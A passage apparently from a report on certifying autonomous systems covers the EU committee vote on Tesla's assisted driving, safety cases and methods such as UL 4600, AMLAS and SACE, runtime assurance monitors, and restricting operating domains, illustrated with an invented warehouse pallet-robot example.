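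Drivers could set the car to go up to 50% over the speed limit. In September ETSC (2026) argued that this setting broke both UN and EU rules. In a letter to ministers in June, ETSC had also cited two American investigations of the US version, one into cars running red lights and the other into failures to warn drivers when camera visibility was poor. It asked how the authorities had assessed whether drivers would come to rely too heavily on the system over months of ordinary use.

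Tesla made real concessions in the autumn. It lowered the maximum by which the car can exceed the speed limit to 10%, and the setting now returns to zero each time the car starts. The driver must hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and warnings about inattention come earlier. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The car can still exceed the speed limit, however, which Sweden had wanted to rule out.

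### The vote in Brussels

The committee discussed the system at two meetings without voting. The agenda for the second, on 6 October, allowed 25 minutes for it (Loupia, *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne*, 2026). The next meeting was due on 1 December, but the Commission postponed it to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). On 10 November the Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes, and the Commission wrote that everyone involved still thought technical changes were necessary.

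On 4 December France, one of the most vocal critics, said it would vote in favour. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that the French transport ministry had asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads. As of 5 December, the system has national approval in about a dozen countries but no EU-wide approval.

French support may not be enough. Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, puts the 12 countries with national approvals at about 28.7% of the EU's population. France has about 15% and Germany about 19%. The German transport ministry supports prompt approval across Europe (BMV, *Aktueller Stand bei der Genehmigung eines Tesla-Assistenzsystems*). If all 14 countries vote in favour, they will represent about 63% of the population, which is still too little,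 so Tesla needs at least one more country. Either Spain or Poland would be enough.

Under Article 39, the national approvals become invalid only if the Commission formally refuses authorisation, and a refusal has to go through the same committee. A vote that falls short of the threshold should therefore leave the provisional approvals in place for now, although Claims Journal writes that a rejection would invalidate them.

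A favourable vote would also trigger Article 40. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) noted that the system appears to go beyond even the planned amendments to Regulation 171, so the regulation would then need further changes. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC objects that an unelected committee could settle this behind closed doors on the basis of one national approval. Updating the rule would at least let Tesla's competitors apply on the same terms without an exemption.

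### Does approval move the experiment onto the road?

Makers of fully automated vehicles can apply under Regulation 2022/1426, so they don't need an Article 39 exemption just because there is no driver. The regulation at first limited manufacturers to small series. An amendment in 2026 began to lift that limit for automated valet parking, according to *EU ADS Type Approval* (2026). Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that a rule written for the technology does not remove the uncertainty that surrounds exemptions.

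Eriksson starts from three reasons the sociologist Jenna Burrell gave for why an algorithm may be opaque: its owner keeps it secret, the observer lacks the technical skill to read it, or machine learning has made it too complex for anyone to follow. Eriksson adds a fourth, which is that some behaviour emerges only when a machine interacts with an open physical environment. An engineer could know every weight in a driving network and still not know how the car will behave when a cyclist hesitates because the car has hesitated.

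Eriksson describes three ways in which the regulation deals with uncertainty. Operational design domains restrict where the car may drive. Tests in set scenarios assess the whole system's behaviour without examining its internal mechanisms. Road testing and monitoring after sale continue the investigation, so there is no clear boundary between testing a car and deploying it. Eriksson concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainty, and that the public become subjects in an experiment as authorities and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the cars are on sale.

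Some evidence can come only from use on public roads. No company can drive 275 million miles on a test track, and simulated pedestrians behave only as their programmers or training data make them behave. Professional test drivers know that they are being observed, so nobody can fully answer ETSC's question about months of ordinary use until ordinary people have used the system for that long. If authorities demanded such evidence before any deployment, they could never approve anything new.

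This reply justifies a limited deployment but gives little basis for choosing its size. Several hundred volunteers with extra monitoring could have provided much evidence about overreliance. The Dutch approval put the system into nearly 40,000 cars in about two months, 16 times as many as an American exemption allows in a year. The comparison is imperfect, because Tesla's cars have drivers and Nuro's did not. But an experiment needs a size, a question and a condition for stopping, and RDW published none of these when it granted the approval.

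Eriksson's description of the public as test subjects is harder to answer. Pedestrians cannot decline to take part, as patients in a drug trial can, because they cannot choose which cars they meet. People also share the road with learner drivers without being asked, but parliaments decided long ago, in public, how learners may practise. Eriksson's argument is therefore a stronger case for more open decisions and clearer limits than it is against approval.

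### Comparing the routes

| Route | What the public can see | Public's say beforehand | Treatment of applicants | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special conditions | the requirements, but seldom the test results | comments on the draft requirements | each model has its own conditions, often copied from earlier ones | the authority can ground the aircraft or suspend the certificate |
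| US exemption | the petition and the decision, without trade secrets | comments on the petition | the same cap for all, but no firm deadline for an answer | it expires, and NHTSA can end it early |
| AI Act sandbox | annual reports; exit reports only if the company and the authority agree | none required for the public at large | common selection criteria, with priority for small companies | the authority can stop the trial |
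| Article 39 | the decision, but not the manufacturer's file | no consultation in the article itself | the same legal test, but the applicant chooses the authority | six months after a refusal, with an exception for vehicles already built |

Article 39 is the least transparent of the routes that lead to sale. RDW says it is limited in what it can disclose because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed. A company has a fair claim to keep its source code secret, but it is much harder to see why the number of failed test runs or the definition of a relevant incident should be a trade secret. American petitions show that an authority can publish the main argument for an exemption and withhold the rest.

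Regulators using these routes do not obtain consent from the public as a doctor does from a patient. People can object in comments, but the FAA or NHTSA can go ahead anyway. Under Article 39, only governments represent the public. In Tesla's case, pressure from France, Germany and others led to tighter driver monitoring and the lower speed setting, but Dutch pedestrians had already shared the road for months with cars that could go 50% over the speed limit.

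Equal treatment depends on the applicant's resources as well as on the legal test. Tesla could supply 1.8 million kilometres of European data and wait more than 18 months, which a small company with an equally good system probably could not do. The choice of authority also matters, because a manufacturer can look for one with relevant experience or one that it expects to be lenient. The committee vote is a safeguard against leniency, but it comes after the provisional approval.

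A manufacturer can disable a software function in every car overnight, but the law allows six months for withdrawal. That is reasonable for winding down a production line but far too long if a system has begun to hit cyclists. In an emergency, RDW would have to use its ordinary powers over unsafe vehicles, and the monthly reports would help only if the problem appeared in them in time.

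## Can a safety case stand in for a missing standard?

A manufacturer whose product fits no rule must still prove that the product is safe, often without an agreed method. According to *Closing the gaps*, a report on automated driving by Burton and McDermid (2023), the regulator can restrict such a system until existing standards are sufficient, accept other evidence that it is equally safe, or prohibit it. Manufacturers usually present this other evidence as a safety case.

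Safety cases became common in Britain after the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which set safety goals without specifying how to meet them. Companies needed a way to justify their own methods (NCC Group slides, 2026). The nuclear industry and air traffic control now use safety cases routinely, and the UN's rules for driverless vehicles require one.

### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this product is safe to use at home". Engineers break the claim down into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. An article from KAN, the German commission that represents workplace safety in standard-setting, gives an electrical example. The product is safe only if its makers have controlled the electrical hazard. That requires an undamaged power cable, which in turn requires adequate insulation. A laboratory test of the insulation is evidence. The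 reasoning that connects the test to the original claim is called the argument.

The context defines the conditions under which the claim applies, such as indoor use by experienced users. Assumptions are statements that the argument relies on but doesn't prove, such as that the current stays below a certain level. Counter-evidence is anything that casts doubt on a claim, such as a test in which the insulation cracked in the cold. Many engineers diagram these elements in Goal Structuring Notation, which has a different shape for each kind.

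Like safety cases, standards contain arguments for why a product is safe, but they rarely spell them out. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that an auditor can check every document a standard requires without learning why those documents would show that the product is safe. This matters little until the product differs from those the standard's writers had in mind, for example when a trained network that has to interpret a crowded yard replaces a simple light barrier.

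### A safety case for a pallet robot

Suppose a company wants to run pallet robots in one warehouse. Each robot uses a trained network to detect people in its camera images and stops for them. If the network misses someone, a bumper cuts the power on contact. The numbers in this example are invented.

The main claim is that each robot will injure people less than once per million hours of operation. The context is this warehouse, with the lights on and a top speed of 1.5 metres a second. The argument is that an injury can happen only if someone steps into the robot's path, the detector misses them, and the bumper fails to prevent harm.

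| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| People step into a robot's path no more than once an hour | two weeks of video from the warehouse | those weeks were typical |
| The detector misses no more than one in 10,000 people in high-visibility vests | 30,000 staged encounters without a miss | staged encounters resemble real ones |
| After a miss, the bumper prevents injury at least 199 times in 200 | 600 impact tests with a dummy, all successful | the bumper touches the person first |

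Multiplying the three rates gives one injury in two million hours, half the limit.

The company also has counter-evidence. In 2,000 further trials with people who wore no vest, the detector missed 10, or one in 200. The company therefore makes vests compulsory and adds an assumption that no more than 2% of encounters involve someone without one. At 2%, the detector would miss about two people in 10,000 overall, and the injury rate would be just under the limit.

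The weakest step is generalizing from staged encounters to real ones. The people in the trials walked upright across an aisle, but warehouse workers also crouch to pick things up. If one encounter in 500 involves a crouching worker and the detector misses one in five of them, that alone adds four misses per 10,000 encounters and puts the injury rate at more than twice the limit. The 30,000 successful trials did not test for this because nobody in them crouched, and another 30,000 of the same kind wouldn't either.

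Crouching could also undermine the evidence about the bumper. A pallet that sticks out over the bumper may hit a crouching worker's head before the bumper touches the worker. The detector and the bumper would then tend to fail in the same situations, and the company could no longer simply multiply their failure rates.

### The ExamAI proposal for machinery

The German research project ExamAI proposed auditing machinery using assurance cases, which are like safety cases but can also cover other properties such as security. Adler and Klaes, who worked on the project, explain that the standards supporting the old Machinery Directive considered only explicitly programmed software. A manufacturer could therefore hardly show compliance when a trained network performed a safety function, even if the network made the machine safer.

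Adler and Klaes saw two obstacles to adding techniques for trained networks to the ones that IEC 61508 recommends. The standard has no measure of how well its software techniques work, so nobody could tell whether a new technique for networks was as effective as an old one for code. Networks also fail too often to meet the standard's targets. At the strictest level, a safety function may fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, whereas networks for common classification tasks err between once in ten and once in 1,000 times, even after developers have taken many of the usual precautions.

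That comparison makes networks look a little worse than they are, because a robot sees a person in many successive images and may need to recognise them in only a few. But successive images look alike, so a network that misses a crouching worker in one image may well miss the same worker in the next ten.

Under the ExamAI proposal, the manufacturer must first show that conventional software could not reasonably do the job and that it has limited the consequences of the network's errors. It must then show both that it has reduced the errors as far as reasonably practicable and that the remaining error rate meets a target. Both are necessary because a company might do everything practicable and still have a dangerous robot, or meet a lenient target while ignoring a practicable improvement.

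Suppliers would contribute their own parts of the case. The maker of an infrared camera might guarantee that it detects workers, on the assumption that their clothes let enough body heat through. The robot's manufacturer can't control what workers wear, so it has to pass the assumption on to the warehouse as a restriction on clothing.

A safety case doesn't carry the legal presumption that comes with following a harmonised standard, so a company that has only a safety case must persuade the assessor.

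### Four methods

Four methods for building safety cases are especially relevant to autonomous systems. They can be combined because they deal with different parts of the work.

| Method | What it covers | What it provides | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | a whole vehicle or other mobile product with no human supervisor | a list of what the safety case must address | third edition, March 2023 |
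| AMLAS | one machine-learning component | a six-stage process with argument templates | version 1.1 |
| SACE | a whole autonomous system in a complex environment | an eight-stage process with argument templates | version 1.1, July 2026 |
| Assurance 2.0 | any system | rules for sound reasoning and for handling doubts | no numbered editions; manifesto of 2020 and later papers |

UL 4600 is the only formal standard among them. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) developed it with the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who describes it as "a set of requirements and safety lessons learned". UL's first edition, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), contained long lists of prompts, written mainly for cars, to keep developers from overlooking known problems. The third edition added lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition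 of UL 4600* (2023). The standard does not set an acceptable crash rate or a required number of test miles.

The University of York developed AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate its six stages with a network that detects stop signs for a driverless car:

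1. Engineers work out what the car needs from the detector. Based on braking distance and the camera's frame rate, they require it to find any stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of images. They also limit false detections to 1% of images and errors in position to 1.2 metres.
2. They translate these requirements into something developers can measure on a network. Here it is a score of at least 0.90 on a scale that combines missed, false and misplaced detections, and the network must reach it in specified amounts of rain, fog and glare.
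3. They specify the data, which must be relevant to the place of use, accurately labelled, balanced and complete.
4. Developers train many networks and justify their choice among those that pass internal tests.
5. Testers check the chosen network on data that its developers haven't used, including especially difficult scenes. They might add artificial fog until the score drops below 0.90.
6. Engineers install the network on the car's own computer, test it again and plan how to monitor it.

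The second stage translates the requirements into a score that combines several kinds of error, so a network that misses signs might still score well if it raises very few false alarms. Paterson and colleagues therefore require developers to show that the chosen score satisfies all three original requirements. They list the choice of precise safety metrics as an open question. AMLAS focuses on networks that learn from labelled examples before release. Version 1.1 comes with a drawing tool, described in the University of York's *AMLAS Tool V1 User guide* (2022).

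*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), also from York, deals with the system around the network. Engineers begin by describing where the system will operate, in enough detail to reveal problems. For an office delivery robot, listing "doors" isn't enough, because a laser scanner may miss a translucent one. The engineers then look for hazardous combinations of a situation, a state of the environment and a decision. For the pallet robot, one such combination might be a worker crouching in a dim aisle while the robot decides the aisle is clear. The remaining stages cover safe behaviour, requirements, design, failures, operation outside the intended conditions and verification. The 2026 edition mainly revised the verification stage. SACE covers only work done before deployment.

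Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is stricter about logic. At each step, developers must explain why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. They also record "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and explain how they resolved each one. To weigh evidence, they ask how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Thirty thousand successful trials with upright walkers would be very unlikely if the detector often missed them. But those trials would be equally likely whether or not it missed crouching walkers, so they are not evidence either way on that point.

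### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case describes what its authors believed when they wrote it. A company can check whether it still holds by attaching safety performance indicators (SPIs) to the case's claims and assumptions. An SPI is a measurement with a limit, chosen so that exceeding the limit shows that part of the argument is wrong. UL 4600 includes this approach, and Adler and Klaes see no reason why it shouldn't work for many kinds of machinery.

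Suppose the warehouse's 20 pallet robots together run for 2,000 hours and meet about 2,000 people each week. An employee reviews 200 randomly chosen recordings each week and counts the people without vests. If 2% of people had no vest, which is the assumed maximum, the employee would count about four. In December, temporary workers arrive and the employee counts ten. If the true share were still 2%, a count that high would occur in less than one week in 100.

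At a share of 5%, the expected injury rate is 1.7 per million hours, well above the limit. Nobody has been hurt, but at that rate the fleet would injure someone only about once in five and a half years, so a company that waited for accidents would take a long time to notice the problem. This company bars the robots from the loading bay, where most of the temporary workers are, and hands out vests. It reopens the bay to the robots after several weeks of recordings show that the share is below 2% again. In the longer term, it could retrain the detector on people without vests, but that software change would raise its own approval questions. Raising the indicator's limit to 5% would stop the indicator from triggering, but the main claim would still be false.

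The vest count wouldn't reveal the problem with crouching workers because it wasn't designed to, but an indicator attached to a broader claim might. The safety case allows for about ten missed people in six months, each of whom should trigger a bumper. If crouching workers raised the number to about 30, the company would know that something was wrong before it had found the cause. Adler and Klaes recommend SPIs partly because they can expose situations that nobody had considered.

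In a dynamic assurance case, software links such measurements to the argument and re-evaluates it during operation. Paterson and colleagues describe a framework by Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai for aircraft that use a neural network to taxi without a pilot. It monitors indicators of the network's performance and has recovery measures ready in case that performance deteriorates. Automatic responses like this suit sudden problems that engineers foresaw. Burton and McDermid distinguish them from revisions to the argument itself, which people have to decide on and which may require new tests, a changed design or tighter limits on use.

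### Permission that grows with the evidence

*Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) proposes dynamic certification, in which the approval changes with the evidence. A regulator might first allow a drone to fly only over countryside in daylight, then add flights at night or over more populated areas if it performed well. The regulator could also withdraw permission if performance declined or a new risk emerged. Dynamic certification changes where and how the system may operate, whereas the FDA's change control plans let a manufacturer alter its software within agreed limits.

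Their main example is a city delivery robot. Designers begin with formal models, which can expose conflicts such as that between delivering quickly and moving slowly through crowds. They then test the robot in simulation, and after that at a closed site, where they create situations in which it is likely to fail. The robot works on real streets only after these tests, under close monitoring, and the designers use the results to update the models.

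Good performance in easy conditions may predict little about performance in hard ones. Ten thousand uneventful flights over fields provide almost no evidence about the safety of flying over crowds. The models and simulations are supposed to help predict performance in the harder conditions, but Bakirtzis and colleagues acknowledge that this needs substantial advances, including more realistic simulation of pedestrians. They warn that without these advances, dynamic certification could become a checklist that reproduces today's practice of deploying first and monitoring afterwards. A company that earns wider permission through a clean record also has a reason to under-report incidents, so the regulator would need data that the company can't filter.

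### What an argument leaves uncertain

Burton and McDermid explain why even a careful safety case can be wrong about a complex system. They separate three kinds of uncertainty. Specification uncertainty means nobody has fully defined safe behaviour, for instance whether a pallet robot should wait or reverse when someone is lying in the aisle. Technical uncertainty is about how the system will perform, such as how often the detector will miss people in poor light. Assurance uncertainty is doubt about the safety case's argument and evidence.

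Accident data can help a regulator choose between remedies. If one manufacturer's cars crash more often than expected, Burton and McDermid suggest that the regulator work with that company to improve its evidence and its vehicles. If every manufacturer's cars have the same problem, the specifications may be at fault, and the regulator should consider changing the rules.

They also recommend that regulators consider how hard a task is to specify and test before deciding what to allow. A function that reads speed limit signs and warns the driver is much easier to assure than one that recognises pedestrians in a city. For the hardest tasks, a developer preparing an honest safety case may conclude that they don't know enough yet. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, still see gaps to close before such systems can match the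 integrity of conventional ones.

### Objections to safety cases

The best-known objection is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will probably find reasons to think so, so Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe.

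The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft in 2006 supports this objection. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, drawn up only a few years earlier, had missed serious design flaws. Those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years, and they had left many hazards open or unclassified.

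Assurance 2.0 responds to this objection by making the search for defeaters part of the method. This should help if the people searching have time, independence and a reason to find them, but a team can also list only the doubts it already knows how to answer. A checklist might not have saved the Nimrod either, since people who already believe an aircraft is safe can also tick boxes carelessly. Haddon-Cave recommended making safety cases shorter and more critical rather than abolishing them.

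Another problem is that nobody knows how to reliably quantify confidence in a whole argument. Suppose the company is 95% confident in each of the three claims about the pallet robot. Its confidence that all three are true could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how the doubts are related. With 20 such claims, it could range from zero to 95%. Researchers have proposed ways to calculate a single figure, but a review that Adler and Klaes quote found "no plausible justification" for relying on these methods when deciding whether to deploy critical systems.

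Bloomfield and Rushby propose using probability where there are data, as for the bumper, and settling other doubts by argument. This leaves the final decision to human judgement. Conventional standards also rely on human judgement, though less visibly.

Assessors also depend heavily on the developer, who chooses the argument, runs most of the tests and owns the data. People who know both safety engineering and data science well are extremely rare, according to Adler and Klaes, and suppliers may want to keep parts of their design secret. An assessor may therefore be able to follow the argument but not see what is missing from it.

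Even a small set of independent tests can reduce this dependence. If the pallet robot's detector misses one crouching worker in five, an assessor who stages 14 independent encounters with crouching people has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one miss. A few well-chosen trials can reveal a weakness that did not show up in the developer's 30,000. The assessor has to think of testing with crouching people, which is a good reason to spend time in the warehouse and talk to the people who work there.

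The hardest objection to answer is that there is no common pass mark. Hawkins and colleagues assume that someone has defined "sufficiently safe" before SACE begins, and according to the KAN article, AMLAS doesn't define it either. Two assessors could therefore agree on every fact about the pallet robot and still disagree about whether one injury per million hours is acceptable. Participants from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies at an ExamAI workshop also discussed how to get different auditors to reach the same verdict.

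Regulators could solve part of this by setting the main claims and leaving the detailed argument to the manufacturer, as the KAN article recommends. For the pallet robot, an authority might set a maximum injury rate or require the robot to be at least as safe as a forklift with a driver. A comparison with an existing system is easier to defend than an arbitrary number, but it requires good records of forklift injuries and works poorly for a machine that doesn't replace an existing one. A safety case can make up for a missing test method much better than for a missing decision about acceptable risk, because the manufacturer benefits if that decision is lenient.

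### Do safety cases find or prevent faults?

Safety cases have a long history, but there is little direct evidence that they prevent accidents. In *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), a report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners about the method's claimed benefits. Such evidence can show that experienced engineers find safety cases useful, but it can't separate their effect from that of the accompanying hazard analysis and testing, which a good team might have done anyway.

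Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three real safety arguments and found faulty reasoning in them (*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, 2006). The systems may still have been safe, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Writing an argument down doesn't guarantee that it is sound, but outsiders could not have found these mistakes if the arguments had not been written down.

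Studies of AMLAS mostly show that people can use it. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists published applications to wildfire detection from satellites, emergency braking for pedestrians and the treatment of sepsis. Paterson and colleagues report that doctors, developers and safety engineers worked together on the sepsis project to define unsafe treatment, and that this was difficult. The researchers at York are still evaluating how effective the method is. A stronger test would be to give comparable teams the same design with hazards planted in it, have only some of them build a safety case, and count the hazards each team finds.

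Developers used AMLAS for a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, but their original hazard analysis missed that the software could correctly identify cancer in a sample yet mark too little of the affected tissue. This hazard came to light only during deployment, and the team then reassessed the analysis. The safety case gave the engineers a record of which earlier conclusions they now had to check, although it had not prevented the oversight.

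## How can design reduce what has to be certified?

The hardest claims to support in the pallet robot's safety case concerned its trained detector. Engineers can avoid some of this work by making the robot's safety depend as little as possible on the detector. If a simpler, conventionally developed part can always stop the robot in time, existing standards can support the safety claim, and the detector is needed mainly to make the robot useful. Farrell and colleagues suggest that keeping AI out of the safety-critical parts of some systems may be sensible for now.

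### Runtime assurance

Engineers call the best-known design of this kind runtime assurance. The main aviation standard for it is F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM International. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, which is the kind of evidence about requirements, code and tests that DO-178C calls for. The design has five parts:

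- The complex function is the untrusted controller, which nobody has developed to aviation standards. It may be a trained network, or a ready-made car component whose source code is unavailable.
- The input manager checks incoming data before the trusted parts use them.
- The safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, or the controller's commands, with set limits.
- The recovery function is a backup controller that keeps the aircraft in a safe state, for instance by making a drone hover or land.
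- The switch passes on the commands of either the complex function or the recovery function, as the monitor directs.

Everything except the complex function must meet the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires. Even at level A, which the draft standard on machine learning does not cover, a small handwritten monitor can be approved through the usual process. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) acknowledges that the trained network may still behave unexpectedly, but the rest of the design should keep this from affecting safety.

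The untrusted controller can also be a person. One of the standard's worked examples is a ground collision avoidance system, which takes control from the pilot when an aircraft is about to fly into terrain. Some designs correct commands instead of switching controllers. A control barrier function leaves a command alone while the aircraft is well within its limits and changes it as little as possible near them. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes putting such functions on VISTA, an experimental F-16.

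The paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the reasoning behind the 2021 revision has co-authors from the FAA and Boeing. But according to the standard, there was no accepted guidance at the time for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. A manufacturer that follows the standard may still have to persuade the authority that its design is adequate.

### When the monitor has to step in

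A monitor has to act before a violation occurs, so ASTM distinguishes the limit that the system must never cross from the trigger threshold at which the monitor steps in. For the pallet robot, the limit might be that it never touches anything while moving, and the threshold would then have to leave it enough room to stop.

Suppose a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object ahead, with an error of up to 10 centimetres. The brakes start to act 0.3 seconds after the scanner takes a reading and slow the robot by 1 metre per second every second. At a speed of v metres per second, the monitor must trigger when a stationary object is

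0.3v + v²/2 + 0.1

metres away. The first term is the distance the robot covers before the brakes act, and the second is its braking distance. The robot takes 0.3 + v seconds to stop. If someone is walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second, the monitor must allow another 1.6 × (0.3 + v) metres.

| Robot's speed | Trigger distance, stationary object | Trigger distance, person approaching |
|---|---|---|
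| 0.5 m/s | 0.4 m | 1.7 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.9 m | 3.0 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.7 m | 4.6 m |

An engineer who considered only stationary shelves would set the full-speed threshold at 1.7 metres, but that distance protects someone walking towards the robot only if the robot is moving at 0.5 metres a second or slower. The safe threshold also depends on braking force. If a wet floor halved that force, the robot would need 2.8 metres to stop for a shelf.

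The monitor also needs a rule for handing back control. If it handed back control as soon as the person was 4.6 metres away, the robot might start and stop repeatedly as the person moved about. A larger restart distance, say 5.5 metres, would prevent most of these interruptions. Even with this rule, the monitor is only a few lines of arithmetic, which engineers can specify completely and test by conventional methods.

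### How good the untrusted part still has to be

Even with runtime assurance, the untrusted controller must still meet some requirements, including a limit on how often the monitor has to intervene. Suppose each robot's monitor and brakes meet the strictest IEC 61508 target of one failure in 10,000 demands, but the trained controller makes them intervene once an hour. The warehouse's 20 robots run for a combined 2,000 hours a week, so an intervention would fail about once every five weeks.

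To keep failed rescues below one per million hours, the controller must not need rescuing more than once in 100 hours. By the rule of three used earlier for driverless cars, the company can show this with 95% confidence after 300 hours without a rescue, which the fleet completes in about a day. Without the monitor, the company would have to show that the controller causes fewer than one collision per million hours, which would take three million hours, or almost 29 years.

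This also makes updates easier. After retraining the controller, the company could repeat the 300 hours and leave the monitor alone. ASTM lists this among the benefits of the 2021 edition, which lets developers upgrade the complex function after certification with minimal changes to the approval.

The arithmetic holds only if the monitor is no more likely to fail in situations the controller can't handle than in others. If one rescue in 1,000 happened in a situation that neither could handle, failed rescues would be about 11 times as frequent as the target allows, however reliable the monitor was the rest of the time.

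### What a monitor cannot cover

The easiest way to lose this independence is to let the monitor use the controller's perception. Suppose the monitor takes its list of nearby people from the trained camera detector instead of the laser scanner. If the detector misses a crouching worker, the worker isn't on the list, so the monitor doesn't stop the robot for them. The robot would hit the worker even if engineers had correctly proved that the monitor stops the robot for everyone on the list.

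ASTM's standard requires an input manager to check unassured data before the trusted parts use it. The input manager checks whether independent measurements agree with one another and with known physical behaviour. For example, it could reject a reading in which a person moves five metres in a tenth of a second. But a person missing from every image causes no such contradiction, so the check needs a second sensor that can detect that person.

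A separate sensor has its own blind spots. A laser scanner near the floor should detect a crouching worker but will miss the raised forks of a forklift. Dust may blind the scanner and the camera at the same time.

Some systems also lack a safe state to switch to. A pallet robot can stop almost anywhere, whereas a walking humanoid falls over if it loses power. If a monitor rejects a trained system's approach to a runway, the aircraft can climb away, but it still needs another way to land. ASTM counts a situation as covered only if the monitor can detect the danger and a recovery function can deal with it.

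The hospital robot's breathing monitor is harder still to protect. If the software misses that a patient's breathing is failing, stopping it does not help. Only another measurement of the patient's breathing would catch the error, and if that measurement were reliable enough, the hospital might not need the trained software.

### An inspection robot for nuclear sites

Farrell and colleagues describe a design in which a small wheeled robot, the AgileX Scout Mini, photographs rooms that contain radioactive material so that people don't have to go in to inspect them. A safety system runs in parallel with the control system, and the two must be physically separate and independent. The case studies come from a workshop held in June 2024, two years before the report came out, so they may not reflect current practice.

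*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on another workshop, in September 2024, with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. Participants wanted tests to show that the AI and safety systems were independent of each other. In the inspection robot, a software agent checks whether the robot is meeting its safety requirements and takes corrective action if it isn't. Engineers use formal methods to verify the agent.

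*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) gives a simple example, a robot that visits four points in a fixed order, avoids known radiation hot spots and ends its mission early if its battery runs low. A supervising controller has three modes. In Patrol the robot works normally, in Caution it continues more slowly, and in Emergency Retrieval it stops and waits for someone to recover it. Because there are only three modes, engineers can check every possible change between them.

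The recovery function prevents collisions by stopping the robot, but if a person then has to fetch it, that person is exposed to the radiation the robot was meant to spare them. A complete analysis would have to include this risk and how often the robot stops.

*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) compares two ways of preventing collisions by a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel and navigates with a trained image classifier. The simpler method surrounds the robot with whiskers. When a whisker touches something, it opens a switch that cuts power to the propellers. This is crude, because the robot cannot steer around the obstacle, but engineers can calculate how reliable it is, and Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that operators could use it now. They add that if the whiskers trigger too often,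 the parts will wear out and operators may be tempted to disable the whiskers.

In the other method, software that follows explicit rules steers the robot away from obstacles. Anderson and Dennis think nobody can yet base a safety claim on the classifier, so they add an independent sensor, such as an ultrasonic one. Either the classifier or the sensor can trigger an avoidance manoeuvre, so the classifier can cause an unnecessary manoeuvre but cannot prevent a necessary one. Engineers could verify the rules with model checking, but in 2023 the tools were academic software and unsuitable for this use.

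### Restricting where the system works

A manufacturer can also reduce what it has to prove by narrowing the system's operational design domain. The nuclear robot's designers assume that they have a detailed map of the inspection points and that radiation levels stay stable once the robot is in the room. They also place the charging station outside. Each restriction removes situations they would otherwise have to analyse.

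Drone regulators have made operating limits a formal part of approval. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) describes work by EASA and JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, on approving an aircraft together with a specific operation. Limits on altitude, speed and location can greatly reduce the risk, and software can check in flight that the drone stays within them. Some conditions are harder to check because, for example, a drone may have no sensor that shows whether a field below is empty.

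These limits make the system less useful. Suppose the warehouse lowers the pallet robots' top speed from 1.5 to 0.5 metres a second, which shortens the trigger distance for an approaching person from 4.6 metres to 1.7. A 60-metre trip now takes 120 seconds instead of 40. If loading and unloading take another minute, each job takes 180 seconds instead of 100, and the warehouse needs 36 robots to do the work of 20. The warehouse could instead fence off the aisles and keep the higher speed, but then the robots could not bring goods to the benches where people pack them. The fence would also become part of the safety claim, so someone would have to make sure the gate stays shut.

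Farrell and colleagues see such constraints as legitimate engineering choices that can make a system certifiable, but warn that a system may be safe only because it is no longer meaningfully autonomous. They don't measure how much usefulness the system loses. A company can estimate this loss for its own product, as in the warehouse example, and compare it with the cost of gathering more evidence.

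### Reactions, rules and principles

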